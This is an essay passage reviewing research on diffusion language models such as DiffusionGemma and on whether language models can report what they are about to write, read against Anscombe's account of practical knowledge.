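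*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models that write one token at a time also typically reach a stable answer well before their written reasoning ends, often in a single step, and that the rest of the reasoning leaves the answer's probability unchanged. Cutting the reasoning by up to 55% had a negligible effect on performance. These models therefore also write reasons for an answer they have already settled on, though they can't write the answer first and then fill in the reasons above it, as a diffusion model can.

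### How DiffusionGemma changes its draft

Unlike LLaDA and Dream, DiffusionGemma can revise its tokens, so Engels and colleagues could watch it change its draft. They tracked its top candidates from step to step on individual prompts. Their findings are mostly single cases. They list as an open problem how often such cases occur.

The length of an answer settles before most of its words. Padding tokens fill whatever part of the canvas the answer does not need. When Engels and colleagues asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences, the model gave padding a probability of nearly 1 at every position beyond 55 after a single step. The finished answer had 50 tokens. If pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i, the expected length is

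E[L] = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

When the number of sentences requested was varied, the estimate of the answer's length was close after one step and almost exact by step 2. In Anscombe's terms, the model had a forecast of its answer under a broad description, as a two-sentence explanation of about 50 tokens, before it had one under a description that gave the exact words. Anyone who read the request could make a fair guess at the length, which makes the forecast less remarkable.

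The clearest revision came on a question about how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer to be given before the reasoning. At step 3, DiffusionGemma was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the most likely two-digit one. A two-digit answer shifts the rest of the text by one position, so the predictions were a blend of two sentences one position apart. By step 4 the model had dropped the longer version, and its top candidate was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and the 9 became an 8. Eight is correct, because the squares strictly between 400 and 800 run from 21² to 28². Counting 400 itself, which is 20², would make nine.

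An ordinary model asked to answer first would have had to choose the digit before writing any of this reasoning. DiffusionGemma used later words to correct an earlier one. But it had not settled on 8 at the start, and reached it only while writing.

Code showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. For a function that finds a particular stretch of a list of numbers, the model first settled the function's name and the markers around the code, then the main loop, and only then the variables and comments, even though these come before the loop. Engels and colleagues saw this skeleton-first order on many programming prompts. A programmer might plan the function in the same order.

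Sometimes the model settles on a word before it settles where the word will go. In the description of a function that checks brackets, *bracket* was a likely candidate at many neighbouring positions at once before it narrowed to its final places. Engels and colleagues call this smearing. They saw none of it when the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, in which an even number is followed by half its value and an odd number by three times its value plus one. Although the canvas had room for the whole sequence, the model still had to calculate the numbers in order and could not guess more than one ahead.

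A diffusion model can make use of a token that it later removes. Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma continue a series like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the two before it, but write "Gold" in place of the 3 in any number ending in 3. In the Fibonacci series, for example, the model would have to write the 13 that follows 5 and 8 as "1Gold", but still use 13 to get 21. DiffusionGemma sometimes did this by putting the 3 on its canvas, working out the later terms from it, and replacing it with "Gold" once those terms were stable. A reader who saw only the finished text could not tell that the 3 had been there.

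It did not always succeed. In some runs "Gold" rose to second or third place among the candidates but never reached first. In other tasks, the model settled on a wrong answer and the words around it before the reasoning was complete, and then could not change them. This was common when a correction would have shifted everything after it by a position, but it also happened when no shift was necessary. Engels and colleagues suspect that the model can correct an answer only if it stays uncertain enough about it until the reasoning is done. The gains that Yeom and colleagues got by keeping the answer's position closed support this explanation. Early confidence can therefore make the model's freedom to revise less useful.

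### What passes from one step to the next

The blend that DiffusionGemma carries between steps needs only a few candidates for each position. To find out what these candidates were, Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 prompts from real users and compared the candidates at every step with the finished text.

Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of the candidates with a probability above 3% were the final token at that position, a final token within ten positions of it, or a token similar in meaning to one of these. The test is generous, since a common word has a good chance of appearing somewhere within ten positions. Still, the result suggests that DiffusionGemma mostly passes on guesses at its own upcoming text. The top eight candidates looked much less orderly in late steps, when one token often has nearly all the probability and the other seven are more or less arbitrary.

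Later work found that a single candidate per position is usually enough. With the original settings, keeping only the top candidate often made the model repeat the same token and never reach an answer. This mostly stopped when the researchers gave the model 96 steps instead of 48 and made it accept tokens more cautiously, which suggests that the other candidates had contributed little to the reasoning.

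In one of the exceptions, DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally chose G and J. Partway through, the researchers raised the probability of H at the first position, leaving it second to G. One step later, this had changed the top candidate at the second position from J to K, which is three places after H.

The researchers changed one particular forecast and saw a different word follow, which is close to the direct test that He and colleagues' work on latent tokens lacked. The change worked for adding three to a letter but had no significant effect for multiplication, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the model routinely works through many alternatives at once.

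The same researchers also found two quite different sentences competing when they asked DiffusionGemma for a palindrome made of whole words. Engels and colleagues had looked for such competition without finding convincing evidence. The canvas first read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which isn't quite a palindrome, and later switched to a correct one, "All for one and one for all". The second sentence had been gaining probability while the first was still on the canvas. Removing the second sentence's words from the predictions could prevent the switch, so these early guesses helped cause the final text before they appeared on the canvas.

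### A partial preference for left to right

The case studies show that DiffusionGemma can write out of order. To measure how much it usually does so, Asaria and colleagues recorded which positions the software accepted at each step. They prepared 686 prompts of six kinds, and their main figures come from 600 texts the model wrote for 120 of these prompts.

They measured the order with a version of Kendall's rank correlation. Take every pair of tokens in a text. Let P be the number of pairs, C the number in which the software accepted the left token first, D the number in which it accepted the right one first, and T the number in which it accepted both in the same step. Then

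τ = (C − D) / √(P(P − T))

A model that writes strictly from left to right, one token at a time, scores 1. A model with no preference scores about 0.

| Kind of text | τ | Pairs accepted in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 28% |
| Code completion (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 49% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 11% |
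| Structured data (JSON) | −0.04 | 72% |

On the mathematics problems, the software accepted the left token first in roughly 58% of pairs and the right one first in about 14%, so the preference for left-to-right order is far from strict. It is stronger over longer distances. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the tokens of the mathematics answers into stretches of 64, the correlation between the stretches was 0.91. DiffusionGemma works broadly from the beginning of a text to its end, but accepts tokens out of order within each part. JSON is the exception, because the request largely fixes its brackets and field names, and the software accepts most of them together.

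The software sometimes withdraws a token that it has already accepted. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 withdrawals, which occurred in 380 of the 600 texts. Excluding those texts changed the correlations little.

These figures describe when the software accepts a word, which may be well after the word has settled as the top candidate. The ending of a text could therefore settle early even if the software accepts the words from left to right. DiffusionGemma's left-to-right tendency may also come partly from its origin as a model that generated one token at a time. In LaViDa, the correlation between a token's position and the step at which the software wrote it was only 0.09 to 0.19.

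### Starting from the end

Some texts, such as the path in the star-graph puzzle, are much easier to write backwards. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained small diffusion models on this puzzle and had them fill in the path one point at a time. The models worked from the goal back to the start, although no one had specified that order. In a harder version, there were several arms to choose from at both ends of the path, but the puzzle gave a point in the middle. The model started at that point and worked outwards in both directions.

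Ordinary models learned the original puzzle too, contrary to the earlier reports, once training also made them predict the description of the graph. They reached near-perfect accuracy in most settings, but as the graphs grew they needed far more examples than the diffusion models. Trainin and colleagues changed the task in two ways to test whether the order of writing explained the gap. When the path had to be written in reverse, ordinary models learned as quickly as diffusion models. When both kinds of model had to give only the first step of the path, the diffusion models needed about as many examples as the ordinary ones.

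Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models had found an order of writing that never required them to look ahead, and had not learned to do so. Similarly, a novelist who writes the last chapter first needs less foresight when writing the others, because the ending is already written.

The advantage also disappears when the model cannot yet fill in the ending. Trainin and colleagues split a path of ten points into two blocks of five and had the model finish one block before starting the next. It filled in the first block forwards and worked backwards from the end only in the second. The same limit applies to DiffusionGemma's long answers, because it writes them one canvas at a time.

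They also made the model fill in several points at once, which shows how accurate its predictions are before the later points are in place. On paths of 20 points, it got 99.6% of the points right when it filled in two at a time, 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. With eight at a time, it got only 4% of the middle points right. The model predicts every point from the first step onwards, but most of those predictions are unreliable until it has written the points next to them.

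## Can such a model say what it is about to write?

Researchers can see DiffusionGemma's candidates for a word several steps before the word is final. A user who asks the model what it is about to write sees only a text answer, which the candidates may not influence.

### Information that a model holds but does not report

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested this gap in models that write one token at a time. They trained probes on the hidden states that a model computes for the prompt, before it writes any of its answer. The probes had to predict six features of the answer:

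- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal a story would introduce, out of four possibilities
- which of five options the model would choose after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be right
- whether it would correctly accept or reject a factual claim

The main experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, making eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The probes did better than chance on all six tasks, even when Dong and colleagues tested them on datasets not used to train them. Very small probes were enough, as performance levelled off at 8 to 32 internal units.

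Dong and colleagues then asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had a rank correlation close to zero with the actual lengths, even though the prompt included worked examples. Most of the tuned models did only slightly better. The probes' predictions for the tuned models correlated strongly with the actual lengths.

The comparison favours the probes, because each was trained on many of the model's answers, labelled with their lengths, while the tuned models were given no practice at estimating length. A probe may also succeed by detecting the kind of question asked, since some kinds call for longer answers. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the information they found influences the answer.

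*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) followed the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 through its training. The researchers showed the model nine numbered sentences, altered its hidden states at one of them and asked which one they had altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The information was therefore available to a probe almost from the start, but the model learned to report it only later. The experiment tested whether the model could locate an artificial change, not whether it could predict its own words, but the same could happen with MTP. Training might strengthen the traces of *umbrella* at *Take* without changing what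 the model says when asked what it is about to write.

Which layer stores the information may matter. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for fictitious characters with randomly generated preferences, such as what Gregor Samsa looks for in a washing machine. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its statements about those preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to make such statements. By then its choices depended on layers five or six positions earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report only what it stores early enough for later layers to put into words.

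If they are right, MTP may do little to improve self-report. The prediction heads read from the end of the trunk, so training can improve their forecasts by adding information in the last layers, too late for the model to turn it into a statement. The heads' predictions don't go back into the network unless speculative decoding turns them into text. DiffusionGemma is better placed because self-conditioning feeds its predictions into the first layer at the next denoising step, so a forecast could reach the positions where the model is writing a report.

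### What would count as a genuine report

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations, not merely use them.

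A model that correctly forecasts it will write *umbrella* after a remark about rain hasn't shown privileged access, since anyone might guess that word. Less obvious cases are common. In one earlier study, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own hidden states, which looked like introspection. But Singh and colleagues matched or beat the models' accuracy with simple classifiers that saw only the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them. A fair test of whether a model knows its upcoming words therefore needs a prompt that leaves the word open, such as a request for a story about some animal. The software should also always choose the most probable token, so that chance doesn't decide the word.

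Second-order computation is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues compare it to reflection in programming languages, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values themselves. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. The reports would be accurate, but the rule would not be monitoring internal states as such. A model asked what it will recommend could similarly run the computation that would produce *umbrella* and give the result early. That would satisfy privileged access, but the model would have represented only the umbrella. To satisfy the second-order condition, it would have to represent something like "my draft has *umbrella* here, but this could still change."

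*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a concept injected into their hidden states about 20% of the time. But Singh and colleagues found that the open models they tested often reported an injection when only the prompt had been manipulated.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only a relevant causal connection between the internal state and the content of the report. This weaker standard fits Anscombe's account better, because a person who says "I'm writing *umbrella*" is not inspecting a draft in their head, which would look like observation turned inwards. A model without second-order computation could therefore still have the kind of knowledge Anscombe describes. Privileged access matters on either standard, because a report that anyone could produce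 from the transcript is no evidence that the model did more than read it.

### What happens when researchers ask

Studies disagree about whether models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models on 30,000 examples of questions about their own answers, such as what the second character of an answer would be. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o did after training on the same facts about Llama, which suggests that Llama had information about itself that the examples did not supply. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Mahowald and Hu argue that such an advantage may only reflect differences between the two models. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random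 starting values, and found no advantage for self-prediction after accounting for how similar the models were. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar report a correlation of 0.24 between models' predictions about themselves and their behaviour, compared with 0.28 when the models answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict it better than other models' explanations did.

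The results on upcoming words are mixed too. In tests by Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted the third word of its output no better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer, even after training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Me, Myself, and π*. They gave models a question and asked them to name, without reasoning first, the k-th word of the answer they would normally give. The models named the exact word between 38.2% (Hermes 4 405B) and 60.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time. Across all the paper's tests, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

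How impressive this is depends on k, which the main text gives as 1 to 10 but the appendix gives as 1 to 3. Predicting the first word takes only ordinary next-token prediction, and the second and third often follow from it, so a model could do well over the shorter range with very little foresight. Naphade and colleagues also compared each model with quite different ones, which leaves their result open to the objection from Song and colleagues.

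No published study appears to have tested whether MTP or diffusion makes a model better at saying what it is about to write. Blandfort and Pawar included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which belongs to a family trained with MTP, but they asked about conduct such as lying under pressure and had no version trained without MTP for comparison. *Introspective Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses "introspective" to mean consistency between how a model generates text and how it checks that text, not self-report.

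### Changing the draft and asking again

For diffusion, researchers could compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, the model it was built from. If DiffusionGemma gave better reports of its upcoming words than Gemma 4 when both wrote one token at a time, the extra training would be responsible. If its reports improved further when it wrote by diffusion, that improvement would come from the writing method. A worse result than Gemma 4's would be harder to interpret, because DiffusionGemma also scored lower on the tests described earlier.

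For MTP, researchers need two models that start from the same parameters and learn from the same text, one with the extra predictions and one without. *SEED* (2026) comes close, using probes to look for future tokens in versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained in the ordinary way and versions trained with a method similar to MTP. Samragh and colleagues' adapters would not work for this comparison, because the model would give exactly the same report with or without them.

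With a model that writes one token at a time, the test could go like this:

1. Choose a prompt that leaves a later word open, and stop the model before it reaches that word.
2. Make two copies of the model at that point. Let one continue writing, and ask the other which word it was about to write.
3. Repeat the procedure with hidden states altered to favour a different word, leaving the visible text as it was.
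4. Compare the changes in the text and in the report.

Using two copies prevents the question from influencing the text. Suppose the states at *Take* favour *umbrella*, and the researchers shift them towards *coat*. There are four possible results:

| | Text changes to *coat* | Text keeps *umbrella* |
|---|---|---|
| **Report changes to *coat*** | The report depends on a forecast that also shapes the text | The report depends on a forecast that the text does not use |
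| **Report keeps *umbrella*** | The forecast shapes the text, but the report does not depend on it | The alteration affects neither |

The alteration is necessary because a report can be accurate even when it depends on signals merely correlated with its subject. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "causal bypass" in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained hundreds of models to report on internal signals, such as the activity of a single neuron, and found that ordinary training on correct reports led to causal bypass. They reduced it by also training the models on altered values. If the models in the umbrella test needed practice first, the practice should therefore include altered drafts.

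The strength of the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

F = P(report says *coat* | altered) − P(report says *coat* | unaltered)

An observer who has only the visible text sees the same text with and without the alteration, so the observer's F is zero. If the model outputs *coat* 10% of the time without the alteration and 70% with it, its F is 0.60, and this difference must come from inside the model. The researchers should also make an equally large but irrelevant alteration, to check whether any disturbance of that size makes the model output *coat* more often.

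A high F could still be a side effect of making the word *coat* more likely everywhere. Lindsey describes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because researchers have stimulated the neurons for that word. One precaution is to ask a question that the word doesn't answer, such as whether the thing the model is about to recommend has sleeves.

To look for second-order computation, researchers could ask the model whether its choice of word is settled, then make the draft more or less certain and see if the answer changes. Singh and colleagues' argument implies that accurate answers would not be enough, since a simple threshold could produce them, and that researchers would also need evidence from inside the network. Atkinson and colleagues measured which parts of the network mattered for making a choice and which for reporting it. The similarity between the two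 averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. A similar overlap between writing *umbrella* and reporting it would suggest that the report and the text have a common cause. Singh and colleagues would also want evidence of a separate reporting mechanism, such as one that researchers could disable without affecting the text.

### When the report and the text share a canvas

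Diffusion adds another problem, because the finished text can look like a correct forecast even if the recommendation wasn't settled when denoising began. Suppose a user asks DiffusionGemma to announce what it will recommend and then give its advice. Both fit on one canvas, and the model predicts both at every denoising step. Whichever settles first, the other can change to match it. If *umbrella* settles first in the advice, for example, the announcement above it can change to match, just as the 9 became an 8 in the question about square numbers.

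The earlier canvas example, with its invented probabilities of 0.65 for *umbrella* and 0.30 for *coat*, shows how misleading this could be. If the software drew the word for the announcement and the word for the advice independently, they would match about 51% of the time (0.65² + 0.30²). On a shared canvas, filling one position changes the prediction for the other, so the words might match almost every time. The model would have been no more certain at the start, so the extra agreement would show only that it can keep two parts of a text consistent.

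Researchers could test whether the announcement follows the advice or the advice follows the announcement by altering each in turn. The announcement is working as a report if it changes when they shift the draft of the advice towards *coat*, and as an instruction if the advice changes when they shift the announcement. Both could happen in the same model. They should alter the blend that self-conditioning carries between steps, not the tokens on the canvas, because the model could copy a new word from the canvas. Lindsey likewise excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier outputs.

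Putting the announcement and the advice in separate blocks prevents the announcement from changing to fit the advice, but it also means that no draft of the advice exists while the model writes the announcement, because the software finishes the first block before it starts the second. The model can only predict what it would write, much as the models in Binder and colleagues' study did. It then reads the announcement before it writes the advice, so it can make the prediction come true by following it. Removing the announcement before the second block would prevent this, but the test would still measure the model's ability to predict its usual behavior, not its access to a draft. If the order of the blocks were reversed, the model could read the finished advice.

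A better design would keep both parts on one canvas and let the announcement's positions attend to the advice, but not the reverse. He and colleagues have already trained diffusion models with restricted attention. The software would also have to decide separately which tokens to keep in each part, since the two would otherwise share one entropy limit. The advice would then develop as it would without the announcement, while the announcement could still draw on the advice's draft. Researchers could stop the announcement at an early step and check whether it predicted the finished advice, and whether it followed changes to the draft. DiffusionGemma would probably need further training under the attention restriction before researchers could conclude much from a failure.

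## Is a model that revises a draft still reading its own text?

In the test just described, a model writing an announcement could attend to a draft of the advice while the advice was still changing. If the model passed, a sceptic could say that it was still reading its own text, only in draft form. Whether that objection is fair depends on what information the model has besides text when it begins a step, and on what Anscombe meant to exclude by "observation".

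### What one step leaves for the next

The comparison below is reasoning from how the systems work, not an experimental finding. In a one-token-at-a-time model, the stored hidden state at position t is a function of the transcript up to that point:

hₜ = f(x₁…xₜ)

Here f is the network, whose parameters don't change while it writes. An operator could delete every stored state halfway through an answer, run the model over the transcript again and get the same states back, apart from small rounding differences. Storing them saves time but adds no information. Each step adds only the outcome of the random draw, and the entropy of the prediction measures how much information that outcome adds on average. With the invented figures used earlier, the draw between *an*, *a* and *your* adds 0.90. Once *an* is written and *umbrella* has a probability of 0.95, the next draw adds only about 0.20 (if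 a single other word has the remaining 0.05).

Models trained with MTP work the same way once engineers remove the extra heads. Keeping the heads for speculative decoding makes no difference, since the software discards rejected drafts and adds accepted tokens to the transcript. Even He and colleagues' left-to-right model with latent tokens carries over only text, because the software discards its predictions for later positions after each step.

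Plain masked diffusion also passes only text with gaps from one step to the next. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) points out that each position is either fully visible or fully masked. In the first step of the umbrella example, the model gave *umbrella* 0.65 and *coat* 0.30, but the canvas for the second step has just a mask at that position. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that standard sampling then computes new hidden states from the updated tokens. The model has no access to its earlier probabilities, and it arrives at 0.65 and 0.30 again because the new canvas supports the same prediction. The canvas also doesn't record the order in which tokens were filled in, so it looks the same whether *Take* or the full stop came first.

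DiffusionGemma passes on more. Besides the canvas, the next step receives the self-conditioning blend, which carries the model's latest predictions. The current canvas isn't enough to recover this blend, but a complete record of the canvases would be. If oₜ is the canvas after step t and Sₜ is the blend, then

Sₜ = g(prompt, oₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁), with S₀ = 0

where g is one run of the network at that step's temperature. According to Engels and colleagues, the blend starts at zero and the canvas starts out random. S₁ therefore depends only on the prompt and the first random canvas, S₂ on those and the canvas after step 1, and so on. Anyone with a copy of the model and all the discarded canvases could recompute the blend. What it adds to the current canvas comes from earlier canvases, including tokens that have since disappeared. The blend goes back to zero at the start of each new block, so the discarded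 canvases can affect later text only through the finished words.

| Design | What the next step receives besides the prompt | What is enough to recompute it |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time, with or without MTP training | Tokens written so far and stored states | The transcript |
| Left-to-right with latent tokens | Tokens written so far | The transcript |
| Masked diffusion | The partly filled canvas | The canvas itself |
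| DiffusionGemma, within a block | The canvas and the blend | Every canvas so far in the block |
| DiffusionGemma, from one block to the next | Finished tokens and stored states | The transcript |

### Recoverable does not mean observed

Even if everything a one-token-at-a-time model has to go on can be recovered from the transcript, it doesn't follow that the model knows its own text only as a reader would. That suspicion rests partly on facts like these, but a recoverable state is just one that the text fixes. The model needn't have got into that state by perceiving its own output.

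The gap is easiest to see before the model's first word, when the transcript contains no output to read. Dong and colleagues' probes could predict features of the answer at that point. In Ma and Rui's rhyme experiment, the hidden states at the line break, before Gemma-3-27B had written any of its own line, influenced which rhyme it used. The model can't have got those states by reading its own line. It got them by processing the user's line, but a person also has to hear a question before answering it, and hearing the question is not how they find out what they are going to say.

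The inference also fails when the software always picks the most probable token. Random draws then play no part, so the prompt fixes the entire answer, and anyone with a copy of the model could recover both the words and the hidden states from the prompt alone. If recoverability meant observation, the model would know its whole answer by observing the question. Any program's output and internal states can be recovered in this way from a record of its inputs and random draws, whether or not the program ever looks at its own output.

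Recoverability does show that the model has no advantage over a second copy with the same transcript. This is a difference from people, who have no such copies. But if a person were copied exactly in the middle of a sentence, the copy would know how the sentence was going to end, and that wouldn't mean the original had learned the ending by listening to itself.

This reply doesn't address the random draw, since the model receives the result only when the token arrives as input. So part of the information the model uses does come from outside, and critics of Anscombe have said much the same about people.

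### Donnellan and the two-factor account

Schwenkler's *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* lists the philosopher Keith Donnellan's 1963 paper "Knowing What I Am Doing" among the early criticisms of the claim that intentional action requires knowledge without observation. Li (2026), in *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge*, describes a common form of the objection, the two-factor account, which holds that people know their intentions and bodily movements without observation but have to observe the results. Anscombe herself raises the difficulty in section 28 of *Intention*, using the example of painting a wall yellow. It is hard to see how the painter could know without looking that the wall is turning yellow.

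Anscombe responds in the same section with the example of opening a window. Someone hears her moving about and asks what she is doing, and she answers "Opening the window" without first checking what her body is bringing about. Xu (2016), in *Is the Knowledge a Man Has of What He Is Intentionally Doing Necessarily Non-Observational?*, finds this inadequate. People may not talk as if they were checking, but that doesn't establish that they could know the window was opening without any evidence of it.

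Anscombe thought the two-factor account was worse. If people know directly only what they intend, it is "just a grace of fate" when what they intend happens. In a passage quoted in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’*, she calls this "a mad account", because she can only make sense of willing such a result as staring at something and willing it to move.

The two-factor account almost literally describes a one-token-at-a-time model. The hidden states favour *an*, but the model has to take the drawn token as input, and at a probability of 0.60, whether that token is *an* is partly luck. Luck plays a smaller part in DiffusionGemma. The software still draws tokens at every step, but the model can replace a poor one later, and the finished text consists of the model's top choices, with no final draw.

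### Limbs, and writing with the eyes shut

Does taking in a token count as observation? Xu adopts Haddock's earlier definition, on which knowledge of a fact is observational if the person needs, besides the fact itself, a reason from their senses for thinking that it is a fact. Anscombe's example in section 8, knowing the position of one's limbs, is supposed to need no such reason. Teichman traces the example to Wittgenstein, who described swinging his index finger slightly back and forth. He could hardly feel the movement but could describe it exactly. As Longworth notes, Anscombe allows in section 28 that people may know where their limbs are because they have sensations. She denies only that they know it by identifying those sensations.

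In models, this separates two uses of a hidden state. A probe classifies the vector at *Take* as evidence that *umbrella* is coming, so a researcher who relies on the probe knows the model's upcoming words by observation. The network doesn't need to classify the vector, because it uses the vector directly to compute *an*. If engineers fed the probe's results back to the model as text, the model would be learning about its upcoming words by something like observation, even though the evidence came from inside the model.

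Pickard, whose view Newstead discusses, thinks perception doesn't require identifying a sensation. On this view, people know their own movements by perceiving them through body sense, without inferring them from sensations. Newstead replies that feedback from the body comes too late to explain what a person knew before moving. DiffusionGemma's blend doesn't fit either view neatly, because it carries information about a finished step, as feedback does, but arrives while the text can still change.

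In section 29, Anscombe says of someone writing with his eyes shut that "the essential thing he does", writing such-and-such, doesn't need the eyes. A model that lost access to its earlier tokens could not continue its sentence, so it depends on what it has already written far more than a human writer does.

Longworth discusses an idea from the philosopher Tyler Burge that might make this dependence harmless. Someone working through a long proof needs memory to keep track of the earlier steps, but memory isn't one of the reasons for the conclusion. A model might rely on its earlier tokens in the same way. However, Burge also once argued that hearing speech merely enables a listener to understand it, a view he later gave up. Longworth agrees that the view was mistaken, because understanding what someone says seems to consist partly in perceiving it.

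A model's own text has something in common with both memory and speech. The stored states from earlier positions are like memory, because the model computed them while working out what to write and kept them. A newly drawn token is more like speech, because it enters the model by the same route as the user's words.

### The draft as an inner page

There is a good case that a diffusion model reads its draft. The draft consists of ordinary tokens, which the network processes much as it processes the prompt. In plain masked diffusion, one step can affect the next only through the words it fills in, so the model would continue in the same way if another program had supplied the same half-filled draft.

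DiffusionGemma's blend looks like an exception, because it consists of vectors that people can't read directly. To measure how much this matters, Engels and colleagues calculated the model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret. If the blend counts as unreadable, the upper limit on this depth is 608,016 over 48 denoising steps, or 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4. The limit falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times the figure for Gemma 4, if the blend counts as readable. Readable seems closer to the truth, since the model performs just as well when only eight candidates per position shape the blend. On that view, the blend is much like a draft with a few alternatives for each word.

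Diffusion models also use the canvas as scrap paper. In the "Gold" puzzle, DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote a 3, calculated with it and then removed it. Trainin and colleagues' path-finding models were far less accurate when they had to fill in many points at once. If these models had already worked out the path, they shouldn't have needed to write down so much of it to find the rest.

A distinction from Haddock supports the same conclusion. When people know something by observation, they can know that the thing in front of them has some feature and still wonder whether they have it themselves. A similar doubt can arise about DiffusionGemma's canvas, because nothing marks the random tokens on it. The model has to work out which words belong to its answer and which are noise, and a writer who had to do that with their own notebook would certainly be reading it.

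### The draft as part of composing

Alternatively, a diffusion model's draft may be like a speaker's half-formed sentence. The beginning of the sentence limits how it can continue, but speakers don't normally consult an inner copy of it. In Teichman's example, someone on the stairs is asked whether they are fetching their camera. They may answer that they are looking for the camera's manual, even if they hadn't had that thought until then. Wittgenstein likewise denied that knowing how one has moved consists in having an inner picture of the movement. So even if something inside a speaker represents the coming words, the speaker needn't be able to inspect it.

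Haddock also argues that knowing what one is doing usually includes knowing some of what one has already done. Someone opening a window knows that they have unscrewed the lock, or at least started to. Keeping track of the finished part can therefore be part of knowing what one is doing. A diffusion model may be doing something similar when it uses the filled positions of its canvas.

The best experimental support comes from He and colleagues' Sudoku models, which solved more puzzles when their masked positions could attend to one another. Those positions held masks and no digits, so they could share only unfinished work on several cells at once. Extra computation may account for part of the gain. Adding latent tokens to a single trained model mostly had the same effect.

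Every layer of a neural network takes in the results of the layer before it. If a sceptic counts a model's use of those hidden states as reading, then the model is also reading its own states while it works out its first word. The objection that it must read to know what it is saying would then no longer be about perceiving its output.

Self-conditioning also has an advantage over the canvas, because the blend comes only from the model's own predictions and the model never has to identify whose they are. Li thinks "identification-free" describes self-knowledge better than "non-observational", and the blend fits that description. The woman who discovers that somebody is ringing a bell, and then that she is the one ringing it, has to identify herself, but DiffusionGemma takes no such step with the blend. Researchers can still interfere with the blend, as they did when they raised the probability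 of H in the letter puzzle and the model continued from a forecast it had not made. This possibility of error doesn't rule out knowledge without observation, since people can also be wrong about where their limbs are.

"Composing" describes a denoising step better than "reading" does, because predictions for several unwritten positions can influence one another within the step. Between steps, a plain masked diffusion model has only the text already written to work from, and the same is true of DiffusionGemma between blocks. The blend is harder to classify because it is nearly as readable as text but contains only the model's own predictions.

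Reading may not matter as much as the sceptic assumes. Li argues that observation is part of practical knowledge, and quotes Haddock's remark that in acting on things "we perceive, not as bystanders, but as agents". Schwenkler argues that knowledge based on perception can still be practical if it helps to bring about what it represents. Only a being like God, who creates without existing material, could act without taking account of how things already are. In Schwenkler's example, Vashti is cracking an egg to make a soufflé. On this view, she could rely on her eyes and still have practical knowledge, because her understanding of what she is making guides her movements.

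By that standard, a diffusion model could read its draft at every step and still be more than a spectator, because what it reads affects the words it produces next. We would still need evidence that the model has to make its text fit its forecast, rather than only adjusting the forecast to fit the text.

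## Is a trained forecast of one's own words an intention or only a prediction?

If a model forecasts *umbrella* but writes *coat*, either the forecast or the text is at fault. For Anscombe, which one is at fault shows whether someone has expressed an intention or only made a prediction.

### The shopper and the detective

"I am going to" can introduce an intention or only a prediction, so the wording alone doesn't settle the question. Anscombe uses "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future, and distinguishes them by the justification the speaker would give. Evidence justifies an estimate, while reasons for acting, if anything, justify an expression of intention. Someone trying to quit smoking can say "I am not going to smoke tonight" to express an intention, and also "I am going to smoke tonight" as an estimate based on their behavior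 last week.

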